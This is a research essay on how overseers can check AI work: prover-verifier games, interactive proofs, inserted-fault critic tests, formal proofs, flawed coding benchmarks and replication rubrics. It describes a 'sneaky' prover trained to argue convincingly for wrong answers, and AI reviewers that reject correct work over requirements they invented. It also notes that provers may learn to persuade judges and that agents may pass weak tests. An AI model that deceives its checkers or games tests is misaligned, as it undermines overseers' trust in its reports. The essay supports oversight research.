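Prover–verifier training teaches a model to present its solutions so that a weaker checker can verify them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a prover and a much smaller verifier on grade-school mathematics problems. They told the prover to be either helpful, by arguing convincingly for a right answer, or sneaky, by doing the same for a wrong one. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions that included the prover's latest convincing wrong ones.

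Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $h$ be 1 for the helpful role and 0 for the sneaky one. The prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}(2c-1)(2h-1)\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When a solution scores 2 points above average, a helpful prover gets a reward of 2 if the solution is right and −2 if it is wrong. A sneaky prover gets the opposite rewards.

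Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a model only to get right answers, its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. After prover–verifier training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were right. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model produced text that people could check.

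The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for the checker. Their system got 56.9% of grade-school problems right, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the original method got 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A rewritten solution can also be easy to check without describing how the solver reached its answer.

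Both methods need known answers during training, because the reward depends on whether each solution is right. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extended the approach from a toy graph problem to checking code with language models, but its verifier also learns from labelled examples. Tests could provide labels for many coding tasks. Where no test exists, a prover rewarded by a fallible judge could learn to persuade the judge rather than solve the task.

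### Lessons from synthetic proofs

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether practice on synthetic proofs helps agents with real verification tools. In an interactive proof, a prover answers a verifier's questions until the verifier is convinced. For example, an agent may have to show that two graphs differ by more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one graph, shuffles the names of its points and asks which graph it was. If the graphs are really the same, the agent can only guess, so its chance of passing 23 rounds is about one in eight million.

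The Merlin-Bench benchmark has 100 tasks. In 36, the agent submits a single piece of evidence, and in 40 it answers the verifier over several rounds. The other 24 use real verification tools: Lean, Dafny (which checks programs against written specifications) and DRAT (a format for proving that a logical formula has no solution). Agents that did better on the synthetic tasks tended to do better on the real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.834 across 11 combinations of model and agent software. This alone is weak evidence of transfer, since a stronger model will usually do better at both.

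The more direct test used study guides. A model read its own attempts at the 76 synthetic tasks and wrote a guide to what it had learned. A new agent spent up to five minutes with this guide before attempting 48 real verification tasks, twice as many as in the original benchmark. A control agent received a guide written without access to any attempts. The researchers ran each condition three times with GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. They also tried two outside benchmarks, AlgoVeri and CombiBench.

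| Agent | Guide based on | Lean (of 16) | Dafny (of 16) | DRAT (of 16) | All 48 | AlgoVeri | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | No attempts | 11.3 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 64.6% | 84.4% | 54% |
| Sol | Sol's attempts | 12.3 | 10.0 | 12.7 | 72.9% | 83.1% | 58% |
| Terra | No attempts | 5.3 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 36.1% | 74.0% | 44% |
| Terra | Terra's attempts | 5.7 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 43.1% | 75.3% | 48% |
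| Terra | Sol's attempts | 7.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 51.4% | 77.9% | 49% |

The guides based on experience did better in every comparison except Sol's on AlgoVeri. But Sol's gain of 8.3 points on the 48 tasks is about as large as the variation between its runs (standard deviations of 5.5 and 9.6 points). Terra's gain of 15.3 points with Sol's guide is harder to attribute to chance. The AlgoVeri percentages are consistent with a set of 77 tasks, which would mean the changes there were only one to three tasks.

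The control also leaves some doubt about what helped. Terra tried guides by two writers but had only one control condition, so at least one of its comparisons changes the writer as well as the experience. Sol may simply write better guides. Terra had also solved 51% of the original 24 real tasks with no guide, about the same as its best result on the larger set. The added tasks may have been harder, or the control guide may have held Terra back. Running Terra without a guide on all 48 tasks would help separate these explanations.

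In another experiment, Terra solved 9 of the 40 multi-round tasks without advice and the same number with general advice about the method. It solved 14 with practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, and 22 with a strategy specific to each task. Some of what carries over may therefore be good working habits rather than knowledge of how to prove things.

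The study gives moderate evidence that synthetic practice helps an agent produce proofs that existing tools can check. This is useful for oversight because formal verification doesn't depend on trusting the agent. But Shu and colleagues tested the agent's skill as a prover, and the real tasks were as mechanically checkable as the synthetic ones. In the sales-report example, Dafny could confirm that the program includes every order before midnight, but someone would still have to specify the time zone.

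### Inserted faults as labels

Inserted faults give exact labels for testing critics, as they do for agent runs. In the CriticGPT study, contractors also agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of an inserted bug, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

Inserted faults can be harder or easier to find than natural ones, depending on how they are made. CriticGPT's contractors were trying to fool a critic, and their bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the opposite with hardware designs, where the inserted faults were small automatic changes, such as swapping one operator, and the natural ones were mistakes by code-writing models. On the same 42 designs, 12 AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%).

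Tests that contain only faulty work also can't measure false alarms, which were the larger problem for these reviewers. Across 114 pairs of correct and faulty designs, they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed faults 59 times. They often rejected correct designs because they had invented a requirement that wasn't in the specification. This could be worse in open-ended work, where many real requirements are unstated and it is harder to tell which ones a critic has made up.

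Another way to test inserted faults is to ask people whether they look natural. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 Python programmers made 377 judgements of whether a bug was real or synthetic and were right 55% of the time. Experts also couldn't reliably identify the inserted bugs in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026). But a model may pick up clues that people miss. A simple word counter found nearly all the planted faults in some of the agent runs that Xu and Gao examined. A set of natural-looking faults can also differ from real ones in its mix of types and difficulty.

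In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had coding agents add features to existing software and collected the bugs the agents introduced by accident. These bugs resembled human edits more closely than deliberately inserted bugs did. Training on 1,200 of them gave results about 2% better than training on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. However, accidental bugs are labelled less exactly, because a failing test shows that something broke but not necessarily which decision broke it.

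Natural faults can have wrong labels too. Mahmud found that in six of the initial 120 pairs of hardware designs, the "faulty" design worked correctly and had failed its test only because of how the simulator behaved. Those six pairs made up half of the faults that reviewers had seemed to miss. Somebody has also usually noticed natural faults already, so they underrepresent the faults that an overseer most needs help finding. Inserted faults can fill part of that gap if they are subtle enough, but a critic's score on them is more informative when researchers also test the critic on natural faults and correct work from the same tasks, as Mahmud did.

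## What stands in for ground truth in long coding and research projects?

When researchers insert a bug into code, they get an exact label for that one fault. To judge a whole project, which may take an agent hours or days, they usually use a formal proof, a set of tests or an expert's checklist. A proof is the strictest of these and a checklist the loosest, but a stricter label tends to cover less of what the user wanted.

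### Proofs of stated properties

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and during the work Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

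A proof checker checks the 180 million lines so that nobody has to read them, but someone still has to decide whether the specification describes the right behavior. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A similar proof for the sales-report program would hold both before and after the bug fix, because leaving out a day's orders doesn't cause any of these failures.

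Richer specifications are possible. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, conforms to the published standard for its format. But engineers had written that standard decades ago, and few requests to an agent come with such a standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and modelling the system. Their point is hard to dispute, though they work for a company that sells verification.

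Another advantage of formal mathematics over ordinary code is that a theorem's statement contains everything that later proofs may rely on. When Anthropic had agents write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded on a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements, which they used to choose what to prove next. A graph of function calls would miss some of the dependencies in ordinary code, because code that calls a function may rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down.

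### Tests, and what maintainers reject

SWE-bench Verified grades an agent's code with tests from the developers' fix. To find out how much those tests miss, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

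METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Some rejections were about style, which matters less to an overseer. Others were for patches that passed every test but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The human patches also show how noisy a maintainer's verdict is. The verdicts were noisy partly because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks. The gap may well be smaller for current agents, since the newest agent in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none of the agents could revise their work after a review.

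METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, gives more detail on what the tests missed. Of 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that METR staff reviewed, four passed the developers' tests and none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one.

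Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers then examined each one. They judged 249 broken, or 34% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

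OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall, yet the best models pass 80.3% of all the tasks. Even if those models solved every sound task, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. They may have benefited from weak tests, guessed unstated requirements or seen the solutions in training. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave training-data contamination as a reason for abandoning the older benchmark.

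### Twenty requests in a row

A benchmark of single tasks can't show what happens when an agent builds on its own undetected mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* with 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. For each request, they took a run of commits in which the developers had changed both the code and its tests. A language model wrote the request from the new tests, and models from three families checked the wording. The agent could not see the tests.

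The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. It can write and run its own tests, but nobody tells it whether the hidden tests passed. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. Before releasing a chain, the researchers confirmed that the developers' own patches passed every hidden test at every stage, so they had a known-good version of the code to compare with at each one.

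On average, ten agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time and 51% of chains of requests. They finished only 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier feature. The table shows the best and worst agents and the leading agent from each of three other developers. Its last four columns give the success rate on a request by the number of earlier requests still failing.

| Agent | Chains completed | With no miss or breakage | None failing | One | Two | Three or more |
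|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

The fall from 95% to 51% does not prove that errors spread. An agent that got each request right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent, would complete 20 requests without a mistake 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), close to the 39% the agents managed. The last four columns are better evidence that errors spread, though they too could partly reflect projects that are hard throughout.

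Cuadron and Gupta used the known-good versions for a cleaner test, giving agents the same request on top of the developers' code and on top of the agent's own code after it had passed every test. Success was only about one point lower on the agent's code, so agents' code is nearly as easy to build on as human code when it is correct. When the previous request had failed unnoticed, the failure rate on the next one rose by 18 points on average. Some of that rise occurs because harder requests tend to follow unnoticed failures, but agents failed those same requests 9 to 19 points less often when they started from the developers' version.

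### How a mistake reaches the next request

In the invented bug fix, the agent moved `end` one day later and assumed that nothing else in the file used it. Suppose the sales commission function also uses it. The report's tests pass, but every commission now includes an extra day. In a new conversation a week later, the user asks for a bonus based on commissions. The agent reads the commission code and assumes it is correct. The link between the date fix and the wrong bonus appears only in the code, not in either conversation's log.

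For nine of the ten agents in the experiment, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour that the request didn't concern. In 23% to 43% of attempts, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request, usually a test from its own earlier work. Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed.

Swapping the faulty code for the developers' version measures the effect of these hidden dependencies without anyone having to map them. Like the pooled résumé experiment, it gives an average over many runs and doesn't identify which earlier mistake spoiled a particular request. Cuadron and Gupta also caution that 20 requests may not form a chain of 20 dependencies. If many neighbouring requests are unrelated, a mistake probably does more damage than the average suggests when the next request uses the faulty code.

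Having another agent review each change worked little better than guessing. The researchers gave each of ten models 2,180 finished implementations to judge, half of them wrong, with each wrong one paired with a correct one by the same agent. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These cases were hard because the agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already accepted it as correct, but an overseer most needs a reviewer to find mistakes of this kind.

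A correct verdict from outside the agent helped much more. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points. A repaired mistake no longer harmed the next request. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which something that used to work broke along the way, by 3 to 9 points.

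With two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. In a trial with two GPT models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. The three strict reviewers rejected correct work at about that higher rate, and their published scores imply that they also missed at least a quarter of the real mistakes. Replacing the hidden tests with one of these reviewers would probably remove most of the benefit.

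### Training an agent to check its own work

Agents in the chains did test their code before submitting it, but their tests barely lowered the chance of a miss. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, suggest that training can improve this. They trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts, using hidden checks as the reward. If $P_i$ is 1 when the i-th test of existing behaviour passes, and $F_j$ is the score on the j-th check of the requested behaviour, the reward is

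$$R=\mathbf{1}\Big[\text{all } P_i=1\Big]\cdot\frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F}F_j$$

An agent that passes 3 of 12 new checks gets a reward of 0.25. If it passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests, it gets 0. Partial credit matters because the training algorithm uses only the differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If the reward were simply pass or fail, and each of eight attempts had a 10% chance of passing, all eight would get the same reward 43% of the time and the model would learn nothing from them.

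The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks, two of which used agent software that it had never encountered in training.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
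| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The researchers ran the trained model once per benchmark. The gain on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take an agent up to ten hours, was four tasks. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so those two results aren't independent. But the improvement pooled across the five separate task sets is far larger than chance would produce. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in the result.

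Mehta and colleagues read pairs of runs on the same task, one from before training and one from after, to find out what had changed. In one task, both named and unnamed functions had to accept default values. The original model wrote code that handled only unnamed functions, then tested only unnamed functions. The trained model started its tests from the named example in the specification. In another task, the trained model had to write a decompressor without an existing program to check it against, so it first wrote a compressor and confirmed that compressing and then decompressing data returned the original. This is a sensible check, though it would miss a misreading of the format that both programs shared.

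These cases show how the trained model succeeded on tasks that only it solved, but not how often it worked the same way on tasks it still failed. As with the puzzle training, a habit of the agent carried over, not a method for overseeing it. An overseer would still benefit, because tests that an agent derives from the specification are easier to inspect than its reasoning. Researchers could next run the trained model on the chains of 20 requests, where a habit of protecting existing behaviour should matter most.

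### Checklists for replicating research

Tests can establish whether a research program runs, but it usually matters more whether its results support the claim. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a restricted kind of research by asking agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agents had to write their own code without looking at the original.

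For each paper, the researchers spent several weeks writing a rubric with one of its authors. A rubric starts from a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions, and divides it into smaller ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements. Each one covers whether the code looks right, whether an experiment ran, or whether the output matches a result in the paper. Every requirement has a weight, and a larger requirement's score is the weighted average of its parts' scores. If two parts have weights of 3 and 1, and the agent satisfies only the heavier one, the score is 0.75.

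Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built a model grader that checks each criterion separately. They tested it on five partial replications that people had graded. The version they adopted, using OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing, and cost $66 per attempt. It still got about one criterion in six wrong. If its errors run in both directions, they may largely cancel out in an overall score, but they make the grader a doubtful guide to whether a particular result holds. The researchers also hadn't tested it on submissions written to fool it.

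Running the experiments mattered. In a cheaper version of the benchmark, where the grader only read the code, o1's scores correlated at just 0.48 with its scores on the full version. The papers' own code was also an imperfect reference, since it was often incomplete or buggy. The developers' patches in the request chains had at least passed every hidden test.

### Was the direction sensible?

A rubric for replication can be so detailed because somebody has already done the research. For the papers in PaperBench, researchers had already chosen the questions, dropped the approaches that failed and reported the ones that worked, and the conference had selected their papers as among its best. PaperBench therefore has no criterion for whether a question was worth asking or when to give up on an approach.

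Suppose an agent investigating why a model's accuracy has dropped spends three days testing whether mislabelled data is to blame, and finds that it isn't. An overseer can use tests to confirm that the code works, and a rubric to check that the comparison was fair and the write-up matches the results. But the negative result doesn't mean that testing the data was a bad choice. To judge that choice, the overseer would need to know what the agent could have known at the start, and what it would have learned by spending the three days differently. Someone would have to carry out the alternatives to find out, whereas for a coding request the developers' patch already shows one good way to proceed.

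Judging the choice afterwards can also be unreliable. When He and colleagues let a model see the rest of a coding run, it usually blamed a later step than it had without that information. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a line of research failed might call a reasonable decision to pursue it a mistake.

PaperBench provides some indirect evidence about direction. Starace and colleagues noticed that the agents failed to plan how to use their limited time, and that most of them often stopped early, either treating the task as finished or giving up on a problem. No rubric item covers planning, so people had to read the logs to notice this.

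On a few of the papers, they also compared o1 with people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning. o1 scored higher in the first hours but then barely improved, and the people were ahead after 24 hours of work. The researchers suggest that the people spent their early hours digesting the paper, which earns no credit under the rubric. An overseer who compared the two after three hours would have preferred o1's attempt, even though it ended up behind.
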